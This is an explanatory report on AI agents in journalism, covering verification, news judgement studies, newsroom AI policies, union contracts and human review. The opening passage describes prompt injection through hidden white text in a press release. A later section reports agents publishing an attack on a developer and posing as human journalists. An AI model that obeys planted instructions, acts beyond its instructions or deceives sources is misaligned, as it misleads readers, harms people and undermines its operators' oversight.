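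A source can also plant instructions in a document, which engineers call prompt injection. A model receives both its instructions and its source documents as text, and may fail to keep them apart. The developer's press release could include a line in white text on a white background, invisible to a human reader, telling any AI system to lead with the new cultural quarter and leave out the rent. Newsrooms can reduce the damage by ensuring that the agent that reads outside documents can't publish anything. None of the errors in the table involved a source deliberately manipulating a news agent, so they don't show how well newsroom verifiers would handle such an attempt.

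Better models should catch more forgeries, for instance by noticing that a letter is dated on a public holiday. But exposing a forgery that agrees with every available record requires asking the person who supposedly signed it, and an agent that can only read documents can't do that.

### Have newsroom agents broken their instructions?

Agents can also do things that nobody asked them to do. The retracted Ars Technica story was about one such case, in which an AI agent apparently published an attack on Shambaugh after he rejected its code. Sam Ellis also surprised its owner, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

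None of these agents worked for a news organisation. At Redazione Zero and SignalNews, agents made errors in work they had been assigned, and neither is a documented case of a newsroom agent publishing a story or contacting a person outside its instructions. Agents at The Wire by Acutus did pose as human journalists when they wrote to experts. That was a serious deception, but the outlet was using the agents this way, so the people who ran it were at fault.

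This is limited reassurance, because outsiders can't inspect the newsrooms' logs and because it is hard to show that an agent broke a vague instruction. Suppose an editor tells an agent to seek comment from everyone involved in the library lease, and the agent emails the brother-in-law's employer to ask about his family. The agent has arguably done as it was told, but the editor would be horrified, and the brother-in-law might have to explain himself at work over an unproven claim.

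### What the records leave out

Even an agent that makes no errors and follows every instruction can only work with the information available to it. Elfredah Kevin-Alerechi, an investigative journalist at the Colonist Report, said at the Oxford conference that AI can't provide data that isn't already available. She was speaking of rural areas in developing countries, where government data may be missing or unreliable. A reporter can gather information in these areas by going there and asking people.

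A little probability theory explains why a more powerful model can't make up for this. Suppose an agent is trying to work out whether the council leader privately influenced the vote on the lease. The evidence should change its view as follows:

odds after reading the records = odds before × [chance of these records if he did ÷ chance of these records if he did not]

If the minutes, the recording and the company register would look the same whether or not the leader exerted influence, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the records don't change the odds that the leader did. Rereading them, even with a better model, makes no difference. If a councillor describes a conversation in the car park, and that account is ten times as likely if the leader exerted influence as if the leader didn't, the odds rise tenfold.

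In practice the fraction is rarely exactly 1. A stronger model might notice something a weaker one missed, such as a gap in the leader's published diary on the afternoon of the developer's visit. Some limits that seem to come from the model's position may therefore come from its capability. But even a stronger model can't find something that left no trace, and people try not to leave traces of what they want to hide.

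Sometimes only a person can get to the records. Reporters for the news agency Reuters photographed tens of thousands of documents from the security forces of Bashar al-Assad, the former Syrian president. The journalist Allison Martell then built AI tools to translate, index and search the pictures. The investigation exposed a plan to hide atrocities by moving a mass grave. The tools made an enormous, chaotic collection usable, but only after people had reached the files and photographed them.

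### Sources who need to trust someone

Niamh McIntyre of the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British non-profit, told the conference that there is little public information about AI companies, so her investigations depend on slowly building sources. She often approaches the lowest-paid workers, such as those who label data or moderate content, because they may be more willing to talk than better-paid colleagues.

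A worker who speaks to a reporter may lose their job if the reporter is careless. They have to judge whether the reporter will keep a promise, which may take weeks. An agent can write the same promise, but its operator has to keep it. The agent's log could also expose the source to engineers, an outside model company or a court if it includes their name and messages. Others can seize a reporter's notes too, but the reporter can leave a name out of them.

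Some sources may prefer a machine. Someone who already has incriminating documents might find it easier to upload them to a secure form than to meet a stranger in a café, and an agent could read them as soon as they arrived. That would help people who have proof and have decided to share it more than it would help, for example, a content moderator who doesn't yet realise that what they have seen is a story and mentions it only in the third conversation.

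Jamie Heller, Business Insider's editor-in-chief, told TheWrap that AI doesn't get people on the phone, witness events or build trust. She uses it for quick stories that more reporting wouldn't necessarily improve much, such as the latest lottery jackpot. This is sensible, but it depends on an editor recognising which stories are complete without further reporting, and the library lease story would have looked complete if the resident had stayed at home.

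### Do calls, emails and transcripts solve the problem?

Software can do at least one thing on Heller's list, which is to place a telephone call and hold a conversation. Agents can also send emails, and Tucson Daily Brief's system follows council meetings through their live streams. An agent that can question people and listen to meetings is much less restricted than a program that only reads documents.

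An agent could recover a good deal with these methods. To settle the disputed vote on the library, it could email all nine councillors and ask how they voted. It could also call every shop on the square to ask whether the developer had been in touch, which few local reporters would have time to do. Many small towns would have no coverage at all without reports based on transcripts, so an agent that reports most of a meeting accurately is worth having there.

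RuntimeWire's Black Hat story shows how much can be reported from a transcript, but OpenAI had chosen to disclose the information in a talk with public captions. The transcript contained only what the company was willing to say to an audience. A reporter at the talk could have stopped a speaker in the corridor afterwards and asked about what it had left out.

In *Ryan Merket*, an interview with the Argentine newspaper La Nación, Merket says that AI lowers the cost of monitoring and initial research but doesn't replace specialist knowledge or relationships with sources, and that a newsroom still needs people who can talk to people. He accepts that some readers wanted more analysis in the Black Hat story, and his answer is to publish the verified core quickly and then keep investigating. That works if the rest of the story is in documents, but six minutes of automated research can't replace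 knowing the right person to call if the rest depends on somebody inside OpenAI.

A transcript also includes only what the microphone picks up. It leaves out the private session, and it won't show that a councillor walked out before the vote unless someone mentions it aloud. An agent can't see the old library either, so if the officers' report calls the building derelict, the agent will probably repeat that. A reporter who walks past might notice that the roof is new and the lights are on.

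An agent that reports by phone and email must know whom to contact, and that person must be willing to answer. Some people will hang up on a machine, though others may speak more freely to one. An agent could get more answers by pretending to be human, but it would be deceiving its sources, and a source who found out might never speak to the outlet again.

A newsroom could have its agent pay a resident to visit the library and send back photographs, but this would work only because a person had gone to look. Human reporters who spend their shifts rewriting press releases depend on other people's records almost as much as agents do, and Mr Gates saw little beyond the dispatches on his desk. But an editor who doubts the officers' report can send one of those reporters to look at the roof.

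## Can an agent judge what is newsworthy?

Language models can usually tell clearly newsworthy material from material that clearly isn't, but they agree much less with editors about which of two plausible stories matters more. Editors often disagree with each other about that too. Most research measures how well a model reproduces journalists' story choices or scores, which is a different ability from working out what a community ought to know.

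### Why newsworthiness makes a poor goal

An agent needs a goal that lets it check its progress. If it is asked to find out how the nine councillors voted, it can tell that it has finished when it has nine names and nine votes. Asking it to find the most newsworthy item on the agenda works badly, because newsworthiness depends on things that are not on the agenda.

Newsworthiness depends partly on the audience. In *Judgment Call*, Chua (2026), now at the Tow-Knight Center, recalls running the Asian Wall Street Journal from Hong Kong in the 1990s and early 2000s. Her readers wanted stories about Asia that colleagues in New York would have thought marginal, and cared less about what to do in New York at the weekend. Newsworthiness also depends on timing and on what people already know. The same reported 5% fall in a company's profit is bad news if investors expected growth, and good news if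 they expected a fall of 20%.

A story also competes with whatever else is available that day. *Testing the Effects of Relative Newsworthiness on News Selection* (Kim and Lu, 2026) reports an experiment in which a headline's newsworthiness compared with the others on offer affected how likely readers were to choose it. A story's click count therefore depends partly on the stories shown with it.

The hardest part of newsworthiness to specify is what a community ought to know, whether or not anyone is curious about it. Builders usually replace newsworthiness with something they can count. An agent that maximises clicks can lead with the front-garden prize every summer, and one that counts named people will rank the list of winners highly. An agent that scores novelty will rank an untried pilot scheme above a road-repair budget that has fallen short for the tenth year running, although the tenth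 shortfall may be the better story.

### A contract and a fire door

Suppose the council that leased out its library meets again a month later. One item renews the street-cleaning contract with the same company at the same price, £2.4 million for four years. The old contract ends in March, and the papers name the company's director and a council officer. Another item changes the licence conditions for rented flats, so that landlords must have fire doors inspected "periodically" instead of every year. Councillors hold a recorded vote on the contract and approve the fire-door change with little scrutiny, in a batch of minor amendments.

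The local site's editor has given its agent a scoring rule with five signals.

| Signal | Contract | Fire doors |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded vote: 2 points | 2 | 0 |
| Spending: 1 point per full £500,000, up to 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Deadline: 1 point | 1 | 0 |
| Named people: 1 point each, up to 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Change to a rule: 3 points | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 9 | 3 |

The contract easily ranks as the most newsworthy item, although it will not change the town's street cleaning. Votes, money and deadlines are reasonable signals because they often accompany news, but they also accompany routine council business, which tends to involve a lot of procedure.

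The editor fixes the scoring in two ways. Spending now earns points only if it is higher than before, which lowers the contract's score to 5. Any change to a rule that protects people's safety earns 5 extra points, which raises the fire doors' score to 8. The ranking is now right for this meeting.

It may still go wrong at the next one. Amendments often refer to a rule without repeating it, so the council paper might say only "In paragraph 7(b), for 'annually' substitute 'periodically'." A program that looks for words such as "fire" would find none, and the item would drop back to 3. Unlike a fixed formula, an agent can fetch the full licence conditions, compare the old text with the new and work out who is affected, so it would probably catch the story.

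Even this version would fail in other cases. If the same paragraph needed a spelling correction, a crude safety bonus would rank the correction at 8 as well. A press officer who learned the rule could add a deadline and two names to every announcement. If the inspection requirement expired because nobody renewed it, tenants would lose the same protection without any item appearing on an agenda. The editor could tell the agent to track expiry dates, but only after thinking of the problem.

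The agent might also pick the right item and miss the news in it. Suppose the council hasn't checked a single fire-door certificate for six years. The amendment then brings the rule into line with existing practice, and the story is the six years without checks. A reporter might learn that from a tenant, but nothing in the agenda would give the agent a reason to ask.

### What Galloni, Alaska News and Chua claim

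Alessandra Galloni, the editor-in-chief of Reuters, told a conference in London in March 2026 that AI tools "don't have news judgment" (Tobitt, 2026, *News agency bosses at Reuters and PA explain differing 'red line'*). She was talking about company results. Reuters' AI receives all of them and is very good at the routine, she said, but it has "real trouble prioritising", so she wants people to stay involved.

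Galloni gave no figures, and as an editor she has an interest in believing that editors are necessary. But she has little reason to criticize the technology unfairly, since by her account Reuters' parent company spends $200 million a year on building AI tools. Her example, company results, should be among the easier kinds of news to rank, because financial readers want broadly similar things and the market soon shows what surprised them. A tool that struggles with company results would probably struggle more with council business. It isn't clear, though, whether Reuters' tool had the forecasts investors were using, which a person would also need to rank the results well.

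Alaska News assumes the opposite, that enough news judgement for its purposes can be written into software. In an interview with the editor Nathaniel Herz, quoted by Chua, the site's agent, Walter, listed the signals it looks for: votes and other decisions, deadlines, spending, legal changes, public safety instructions, conflict, named people, and the communities affected. People also point it towards tips, documents or angles. An agent can be wrong about how it works, but this account is plausible and resembles scholars' lists of news values for human journalists.

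Walter's list works better for the council than the first scoring rule, because "legal changes" should cover the fire doors. But like any list of news values, it doesn't rank its items, so a person or a model has to set the weights. The choice of signals is also an editorial position. Herz raised questions about the political leanings of the site's founders, one of whom is a spokesman for Alaska's Republican governor. A site could use a neutral-looking list and still slant its coverage through the weights.

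Perhaps the order matters less if the site can publish everything. Chua starts from the view that AI can spot patterns, but judging which ones matter is broadly a human domain. She then argues that much of what editors call judgement was a sensible response to shortages. Her paper in Hong Kong had about 80 journalists, an average of 24 pages and busy readers. Promising ideas were dropped because nobody was free to follow them up. Editors weighed all of this in what she calls a black box and described the resulting decisions as "news judgment", though they owed a lot to staffing.

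The history of gatekeeping supports her. Mr Gates, the wire editor in White's study, often dropped usable dispatches because he had run out of space or time. According to the teaching text *News Values*, an evening television programme may skip an event because it won't produce good pictures and show a less important one that will.

On this argument, the small-town site can run both the contract story and the fire-door story. No reporter was going to write the fire-door story, so it does not compete with a better one by a human. Chua asks what newsrooms should cover if they can cover 50 times as much as they do now.

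Herz told Walter that its site already had more stories than any "rational, healthy reader" would want to sort through. Chua accepts that a flood of stories strains readers' attention, but she expects this to become a distribution problem, which software can help solve by getting each niche story to the right reader. That would work well for a tenant who lives behind one of the fire doors. But a voter who owns a house has no personal stake in fire doors and may never receive the story, despite having a say in who runs the council, so somebody still has to decide which few stories the whole town should see.

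Some of the old limits were also useful because they kept down the number of errors. Suppose a site publishes 20 stories a day and 2% are wrong, which is two wrong stories every five days. If it publishes 50 times as many at the same error rate, 20 stories will be wrong every day, and each may need a correction, a reply or an apology. Space on the page is now almost unlimited, but staff still have limited time to handle complaints.

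Chua also points out that human judgement has had blind spots. Her example is how poorly The New York Times served the city's LGBT readers in the 1970s and 1980s. More capacity alone wouldn't have corrected that failure, because editors who don't think a group's lives are news can ignore them however many pages they have. It isn't obvious that a model would do better. In *Journalistic Agency and Power in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, Thäsler-Kordonouri and Koliska (2025) warn that without specific instructions a generative model tends towards the average answer and may pass over minority perspectives. Their paper is theoretical and does not test this on story selection.

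### How often do models and journalists agree?

Hagar, Silver and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Assisted News Discovery in High-Volume Information Streams*, tested whether language models could judge newsworthiness on a beat the researchers knew well, the use of AI in newsrooms. Their prompt listed timeliness, impact, controversy and appeal to a general audience as criteria. Five OpenAI models used it to score 75 examples from trade articles on a scale of 1 to 5, and three of the researchers scored the same examples.

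The models gave the same score as the researchers' average in 14 to 46% of cases, and came within one point in 72 to 92%. The second range is less impressive than it sounds, because on a five-point scale a program that always answered 3 would be within one point of every score from 2 to 4. All five models also made larger squared errors than a program that gave every example the same score, the researchers' overall average. Part of the error came from the models scoring too generously, which is easy to correct. They ranked the examples in a somewhat similar order to the researchers, with correlations of .23 to .52, where 1 would be a perfect match. GPT-5, the newest of the five, agreed with the researchers less often than the smaller o4-mini, so a newer model isn't automatically a better judge of news.

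The three researchers hardly agreed with one another, scoring between .03 and .29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A model can't match all three when they disagree. The study does not report how often two researchers gave the same score, so we can't tell whether the models agreed with the researchers less often than the researchers agreed with one another.

Hagar and colleagues then ran their system on live news alerts for a week. It found 274 examples in 89 articles, and a reporter on the team scored a random sample of 20. The average scores were close, at 3.27 for the system and 3.47 for the reporter, but the two often disagreed on individual examples. They gave the same score 26.7% of the time and came within one point of each other 46.7% of the time. Those percentages match 4 and 7 out of 15, so the comparison may have covered only 15 of the 20 examples.

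How the system and the reporter disagreed is more informative than how often. The system overrated vague ideas that sounded new, such as "AI-driven investigative tools", when the reporter wanted concrete details before spending time on them. It underrated plainer projects that were having a real effect, even though the prompt asked for impact as well as novelty. Still, three of the items that both the system and the reporter rated highly were new to the reporter, who covers the subject for a living. A typical run cost about 15 cents, which is good value for finding leads that somebody will then check.

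In a larger comparison, Mel and Noir (2025), in *Public Service Algorithm*, had 27 editors at European public broadcasters and eight models rate 30 articles on four values: in-depth analysis, diversity, relevance across borders and a forward-looking approach. The editors' scores for the same article were typically spread over about two points, even though they had attended a briefing and received written definitions. They agreed most on articles that clearly lacked one of the four values.

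In the best models, up to 75% of the five top-rated articles were also in the editors' top five, compared with an average of 17% for random picks. The 75% must be an average over several criteria, since two lists of five can only overlap by a multiple of 20%. The result is strong, but the models were matching the editors' combined scores, which smooth out disagreement between editors. The paper reports over 4,000 ratings, but 27 editors rating 30 articles on four values could produce at most 3,240, so that number needs checking.

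Even individual news values are hard to agree on. Cheema, Azimi and colleagues tested models on detecting four of them in texts: sentiment, nearness, timeliness and the presence of elites. Their human annotators reached only moderate agreement (.41), although these qualities look fairly factual.

*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) uses editors' placement of articles on newspaper homepages instead of asking editors for scores. It tests how well models can predict whether an article from the top 30% of an archived homepage sat in the upper or lower half of that area. A model that used only checkable rules scored .572. This is roughly the probability that it would rank a randomly chosen upper article above a randomly chosen lower one, so .5 is chance. Adding criteria that people can put into words made almost no difference. The full model, which could also learn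 patterns nobody had stated, reached .630.

The researchers deliberately made the task difficult. Most homepages put disasters and breaking news at the top and lifestyle articles at the bottom, so they balanced the topics to stop a model from succeeding just by recognising the subject. They also kept articles from the same snapshot together so that the model couldn't learn from one page which stories were big that week and use this on another.

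In an older study, *Modeling "Newsworthiness" for Lead-Generation Across Corpora* (2021), Spangher, Peng and colleagues trained a model to tell front-page articles from the rest of the paper. It scored .93, which is far higher on the same kind of scale. The two findings are compatible because separating the front page from the rest is a coarser task than ordering stories that have all reached the top of a homepage.

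| Study | What people and models judged | Agreement among people | Agreement between models and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hagar and colleagues, test set | Newsworthiness of 75 examples, from 1 to 5 | .03 to .29, where 0 is chance | Same score 14–46%; within one point 72–92% |
| Hagar and colleagues, field test | Newsworthiness of a small sample of leads | One reporter only | Same score 26.7%; within one point 46.7% |
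| Mel and Noir | 30 articles on four editorial values | Scores typically spread over about two points | Up to 75% of the top five |
| *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* | Position near the top of a homepage | No figure | .630, where .5 is a coin toss |

These studies are better evidence about the models inside agents than about agents themselves, because in all of them the model judged material that somebody had given it. An agent could first look up what other outlets had reported and what had changed since, which might improve its scores, particularly for timing.

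### Can an editor put the missing part into words?

If instructions are the problem, better ones might help. Mel and Noir gave the editors short definitions, because an experienced journalist can fill in the gaps, and gave the models longer ones with examples. They say translating human definitions into instructions for a model is a challenge that needs more research.

Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, looked for the limits of this approach. One model labelled texts according to an instruction, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise. A second model saw only the labelled texts and had to write an instruction that would produce the same labels. The researchers then checked how well the new instruction reproduced the original labels on fresh texts. They did this for about 1,200 concepts and estimated how the results would change as models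 grew more capable.

Concepts that depend on a local pattern passed easily from one model to the other, and concepts that depend on the structure of a whole text may do so with stronger models. Improvement levelled off for concepts related to identity and awareness of social groups. People had moderate to high agreement on 76% of the concepts that were hard for the models, so vague concepts are not the only cause of the difficulty.

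"What this town ought to know" may well belong in the third group, because it depends on who lives there and what they owe one another. This is an extrapolation, since the paper's example of such a concept is "comic voice". The homepage result also suggests this, since stated criteria added so little. But the part of editors' choices that no model predicted need not reflect unspoken wisdom. *NewsHomepages* (2025), which describes a collection of homepages from thousands of news organisations, acknowledges that its models leave out ethics, editorial mandates and audience figures. An unexplained choice might reflect any of these, or an editor's fatigue.

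### Predicting a choice and making a good one

To train or test a model, researchers need examples with known answers, which they usually take from journalists' past decisions. *Tracking the Newsworthiness of Public Documents* (2023) collected 13,000 policy proposals from San Francisco's Board of Supervisors and identified which ones the San Francisco Chronicle had covered. The newspaper had covered only 2 to 6% of them, so a program that predicted "no story" every time would be right at least 94% of the time without identifying any of the covered proposals. The paper's models ranked the proposals instead, and journalists found the rankings helpful.

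Their label records which proposals the Chronicle covered, but not why it left others out. A proposal may have gone uncovered because it was dull, because the reporter was on holiday, or because nobody at the paper knew anyone it affected. If Chua is right about scarcity, a model trained on such records learns the effects of shortages along with editorial judgement, and reproduces those effects in newsrooms where the shortages no longer exist.

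A model's news judgement is usually measured by how closely it matches a newspaper's coverage, so a model can score lower for finding stories the paper missed. For example, if a local paper covered five of 100 council items and should have covered two more, a model that picks all seven scores 98%, while one that copies the paper's choices scores 100% despite missing two.

*Exploring the News Judgment of Large Language Models* (Long, McCray and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where agreement with past editors would be a bad sign. American news media have given missing white women far more attention than other missing people. The researchers told eight models to act as an assignment editor at a local newspaper, gave them 20 fictional missing-person cases at a time, and asked them to pick a few for in-depth reporting. They assigned race and sex at random, so the cases about white women were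 not better stories on average than the others.

Contrary to the old preference, most of the models picked people described as "Black" more often than people described as "white", and GPT-4o did so by about two to one. Only Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking chose almost equally. The difference largely disappeared when a person's race was implied by their name instead of stated.

Whether this counts as good judgement depends on the standard. The models did not repeat human editors' past choices, and most editors would now welcome that, but they also failed to treat similar cases equally. A newspaper could defend the preference as a way to make up for years of neglect, but it would then have to explain why the effect should depend on whether a police notice uses the word "Black". This suggests that the models were reacting to the wording rather than applying a consistent standard for whose disappearance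 deserves attention.

Reporters also learn news judgement largely by copying the people around them, and nobody makes a new editor prove that their choices are the ones a community needed, so it would be unfair to treat the lack of such proof as a failing peculiar to machines. Without that proof, however, high agreement with editors supports the modest claim that an agent can stand in for an editor on routine selections, but gives little support to the claim that it can judge what matters.

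A direct test would need a standard that doesn't come from the editors' own choices. Researchers could ask residents a year later which council decisions had affected them, and compare their answers with what the agent and the editor each picked at the time. But hindsight would bias the answers. If no fire broke out that year, hardly any resident would mention the fire doors, although the danger was real and they should have heard about it.

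## Which decisions do news organisations keep for people, and does human review work?

Reuters, the BBC, the Guardian and Business Insider let AI write some things and require a person to check the result before readers see it. PA Media, a British news agency, does not let AI write for its wire. Human checks catch some errors, but nobody seems to have measured how many they miss in a working newsroom. Checking drafts also gives an editor no control over stories that the software never drafted.

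### The rules at five news organisations

Reuters uses a tool called Fact Genie to extract news from company announcements and draft headlines and "urgents", reports of up to three paragraphs that begin with the main news, such as whether profit rose or fell. Tobitt reports that Alessandra Galloni, the editor-in-chief, doubts that AI has news judgement and says a person makes sure each draft is correct before Reuters sends it out. Reuters also lets AI summarise press releases, but not generate pictures or video. Galloni favours this arrangement because people catch the software's mistakes and the software gives reporters time to take sources to lunch and get scoops.

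Some of these checks must be very short. The media scholars Bucy and Jalalian Ebrahimi (2026) report in *AI is reshaping newsrooms, but not in the same way* that Reuters can publish some financial alerts in six to eight seconds. In that time a person could check a profit figure against the announcement, but could not find out whether the company had changed how it calculates profit. Traders react quickly to a wrong figure, so Reuters soon learns of such mistakes. Bucy and Jalalian Ebrahimi note that an error in political or investigative reporting may go unnoticed for months or years.

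PA's editor-in-chief, Jack Lefley, calls AI-generated wire content "a red line". At the London conference where Galloni spoke, the host asked him whether PA would let AI turn several press releases into a summary. He said no, and Galloni said that Reuters does. PA does use AI to transcribe recordings, search its archive and examine large datasets. From 2018 until early 2026, its RADAR project also turned templates written by journalists into local versions of data stories, so Lefley seems to object to machines choosing the words, not to automation in general. He said PA's customers, who are publishers and broadcasters, get a reliable first report from somebody in the courtroom or in Parliament, so his reasons are trust and brand. Zach Seward, who leads AI work at The New York Times, described a similar rule to TheWrap, under which staff may use AI to think of headlines but not to write articles.

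The BBC has one tool that summarises long articles in bullet points and another that rewrites local stories in the BBC's style. A journalist approves each result. In an interview published by the EBU (2025), a speaker apparently from the BBC said its internal guidance was not to use generative AI directly to create news content. Rewriting a local story comes close to doing so, although a reporter has already established the facts. Talfan Davies of the BBC said it keeps human oversight because of the "risk of error", according to the broadcasting trade site IBC. He also wanted to label any use of AI that might leave audiences feeling misled.

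The Guardian's 2023 code said journalists should not put AI-generated text or images directly into published work except in exceptional cases that a senior editor had approved. MediaPost's *'The Guardian' Updates Its Editorial Code* quotes the main reason, which was that the technology was unreliable and made unpredictable errors. The code also mentioned plagiarism and intellectual property. In March 2026 the Guardian revised its guidance to allow limited uses, such as describing pictures for people who use screen readers, analysing parliamentary documents and transcribing audio.

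Accounts of the revision differ on how often a senior editor must give permission. Bucy and Jalalian Ebrahimi write as if every such use needs it. But in a statement quoted by the trade site Creative Brands, the chief executive and the editor-in-chief require it for "significant elements generated by AI" in a piece of work. Under that wording, an AI-written passage would need permission, but a transcript probably would not. The Guardian has also made AI training compulsory for all staff, according to *The Guardian updates its AI policies around training, trust and in-house tools*. The article also quotes a line about lived experience being "our unique contribution", which is an argument about the brand.

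Business Insider lets AI do the most writing. *Business Insider launching AI pilot for “quick news stories”* (Roush, 2025) reproduces a memo to staff from the editor-in-chief, Jamie Heller. For a month, a customised chatbot was to write a few stories a day from a piece of news and from archive articles that staff had selected. An editor would then edit each story, which would carry an AI byline. People would therefore still choose the sources and decide whether to publish, and apparently choose the subjects too, but the software would write the first draft and so choose the initial framing. Heller wanted to see whether the tool would free her staff for more distinctive work.

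| Organisation | What AI may write | What people keep | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters | Headlines, first short reports, summaries | The check before release; all pictures and video | Competence; reporters' time |
| PA Media | Nothing for the wire | All wire content | Trust; brand |
| BBC | Summaries and restyled versions of existing stories | Original news content; approval of each item | Competence; trust |
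| The Guardian | Picture descriptions and transcripts; larger elements by permission | Permission and oversight | Competence; copyright; brand |
| Business Insider | Short news stories | Choice of archive material; editing and release | Staff time |

If AI improved, some of these reasons would stop applying sooner than others. If a model made no mistakes, the reason Talfan Davies gave for human oversight at the BBC would no longer apply, but the BBC would still have its reason for using labels. PA would also still have a reason for its rule, because a better model still would not have been in the courtroom. But that reason doesn't explain the whole rule. Nobody needs to be in a courtroom to summarise press releases, so the kind of agency PA wants to be better explains why it doesn't let AI summarise them. No organisation in the table gives the law as its main reason, although the Guardian's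 concern about copyright is partly legal.

### Contracts that fix the rules

Managers can revise an AI policy whenever they like, and unions have tried to prevent this by putting the rules into contracts. By February 2026, 57 of the 283 contracts that the NewsGuild, an American journalists' union, had negotiated mentioned AI, according to WTOP News' *Growing more complex by the day* (2026).

The investigative outlet ProPublica's policy requires journalists to review any work done with AI and the outlet to tell readers about it. Scott reports in *ProPublica journalists go on strike partly over use of AI* that the union accepted these principles but wanted them in its contract, along with a commitment that AI would not replace jobs. A ProPublica spokesman, Tyson Evans, had argued to WTOP News against fixing editorial choices in an agreement that runs for several years. His argument is reasonable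 for rules based on what AI can currently do, because a model can improve a great deal during a three-year contract, but it is weaker against a promise that a person will read each story.

Most of the agreements protect journalists' jobs and names more than editorial decisions. In June 2026, 52 journalists at five McClatchy newspapers in Washington and Idaho won a three-year contract. KNKX's *Pacific Northwest newspapers secure contract with McClatchy* (2026) reports that McClatchy may not use AI to replace the journalists, cut their hours or impersonate them, and must tell readers when it uses AI-generated content. The company also cannot force reporters to use AI, according to Boise State Public Radio's *After yearlong union bargaining, Idaho Statesman news team reaches deal* (2026). Michael Lycklama, the union's chair in Idaho, said members can review any AI that affects their work.

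The clause on impersonation addresses a real grievance. The newspaper chain McClatchy has a tool that uses Anthropic's Claude to repackage articles at different lengths. At the Centre Daily Times in Pennsylvania, these versions carried a generic AI byline until February 2026, when the newspaper began putting reporters' names on them, according to Straight Arrow's *A major newspaper chain is pivoting to AI-created articles* (2026). All seven reporters there later asked the company to recognise their union, and control of their bylines was one of their priorities. Readers who find a mistake in such an article will blame the named reporter, who may not have chosen any of the wording.

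Journalists at three other local newspapers, in Skagit County, Washington, got less say over AI. Fletcher (2026) explains in *Skagit News Workers settle for deal* that their owner must give notice when it changes its AI rules and negotiate over the effects if the union asks, but can still make the change. Negotiation gives the journalists a hearing and possibly compensation.

An agreement to use AI only to support journalists may also have little effect during a labour dispute. When nearly 500 Guardian journalists went on strike in December 2024, managers allegedly used ChatGPT and Claude to suggest headlines and describe pictures. Bucy and Jalalian Ebrahimi note that management disputes the details. If the allegation is right, tools meant to help editors temporarily did part of their job, including work on headlines, which involves deciding how to frame a story.

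### The Politico arbitration

The clearest ruling on human review concerns the American political news site Politico. Its contract with the PEN Guild, a NewsGuild unit, requires 60 days' notice and good-faith bargaining before the company introduces AI tools that substantially affect journalists' jobs. When Politico uses AI in newsgathering, it must follow its own ethical standards and provide human oversight. In 2024 it launched two products without giving that notice.

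One product, Live Summaries, covered the Democratic convention and the vice-presidential debate prominently on the homepage. The other, Report-Builder, wrote 500-word policy reports for paying subscribers. An arbitrator ruled in November 2025 that Politico had broken the contract. According to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), he found that nobody had edited the summaries and that Politico had not corrected errors in them. The reports contained "glaring errors" that would not have met the newsroom's standards. This is the winning side's account, but it quotes the arbitrator directly.

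Politico later agreed to shut down Report-Builder and not to bring back Live Summaries, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*. The ruling came about 15 months after the union filed its grievances in August 2024. The contract therefore gave the journalists power over Politico's future products but could not prevent the errors that appeared on the homepage on convention night.

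The arbitrator limited his finding to AI "as used in these instances", which he wrote could not "yet" rival human output in accuracy and reliability. He was also interpreting one contract, so a newsroom without such a clause could launch the same products.

The ruling is awkward for personalised news. Report-Builder wrote reports on request, so an editor could have checked them first only by making subscribers wait. A strict requirement for human review would therefore rule out most products of this type, however accurate they became.

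Unions also care about who does the reviewing. The German publisher Axel Springer owns both Politico and Business Insider (Ponsford, 2025, *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published ‘glaring errors’*). *Business Insider union slams AI effort* (Roush, 2025) reports that when Business Insider announced its AI byline, its union complained that the editors checking the stories might not be union members. An editor outside the union could check a story's accuracy equally well, but a union member may find it easier to refuse to approve a bad one.

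### How well do people check a machine's work?

In February 2026 the Baltimore Sun published two news articles that AI had written and the paper's staff had edited, but the staff missed an error. In a statement to the radio station WYPR, the Sun's publisher, Trif Alatzas, mentioned "the error we should have caught and have since corrected" (WYPR's *Newswriter unions slam Baltimore Sun's trial use of AI in news analysis* (2026)). The staff had good reason to read the articles carefully, since AI-written articles were new to the paper and likely to attract criticism.

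Editors also miss mistakes in articles by people, so one error proves little. The particular worry about AI is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), a paper on scientific writing with AI, distinguishes two errors it can cause. People may accept something false that the machine produced, or they may fail to notice a problem that the machine missed. An editor who approves "unanimously" in a report of a five-to-four vote has made the first error. An editor who doesn't notice that the council leader's reply is missing has made the second, which is harder to avoid because nothing on the page looks wrong.

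The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of suggestions from an AI system, some of them wrong. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort, or if they had a favourable view of AI. The report does not give the size of these effects, so a newsroom cannot use them to estimate how many errors its editors would miss.

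Labelling data also differs from editing news. A professional editor may check more carefully than a participant in an experiment, particularly when their reputation is at risk, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that automation bias appears to vary with accountability, the task and the interface. There seems to be no comparable experiment with working journalists. Still, the finding about effort suggests that newsrooms could easily improve review by simplifying rejection. If an editor can approve a draft with one click but must fill in a form to reject it, the system discourages corrections.

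The closest evidence from a newsroom comes from *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (2025), which followed student journalists who used AI to turn news stories into short video scripts. The students edited the AI's drafts before submitting them to an editor, who still found 15 major problems and 19 minor ones. Some scripts were so cheerful that they sounded like advertisements. The researchers traced 26 of the 34 problems to the AI, including 11 of the major ones.

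This study was not an experiment, and the AI may have caused most of the problems simply because it wrote most of the text. Nobody counted the errors that the students removed or those that the editor missed. But the study gives a reason to have someone who did not work on a script check it. An editor who was new to each script noticed AI mistakes that the students had overlooked when they worked on it with the AI.

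Some people have the opposite bias. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* cites experiments by Fiedler and Döpke in which readers rated the same academic text lower when it was labelled as AI-written. A suspicious editor might therefore check AI drafts more closely than human ones. But suspicion can also lead an editor to spend time on awkward phrases and still miss a wrong figure.

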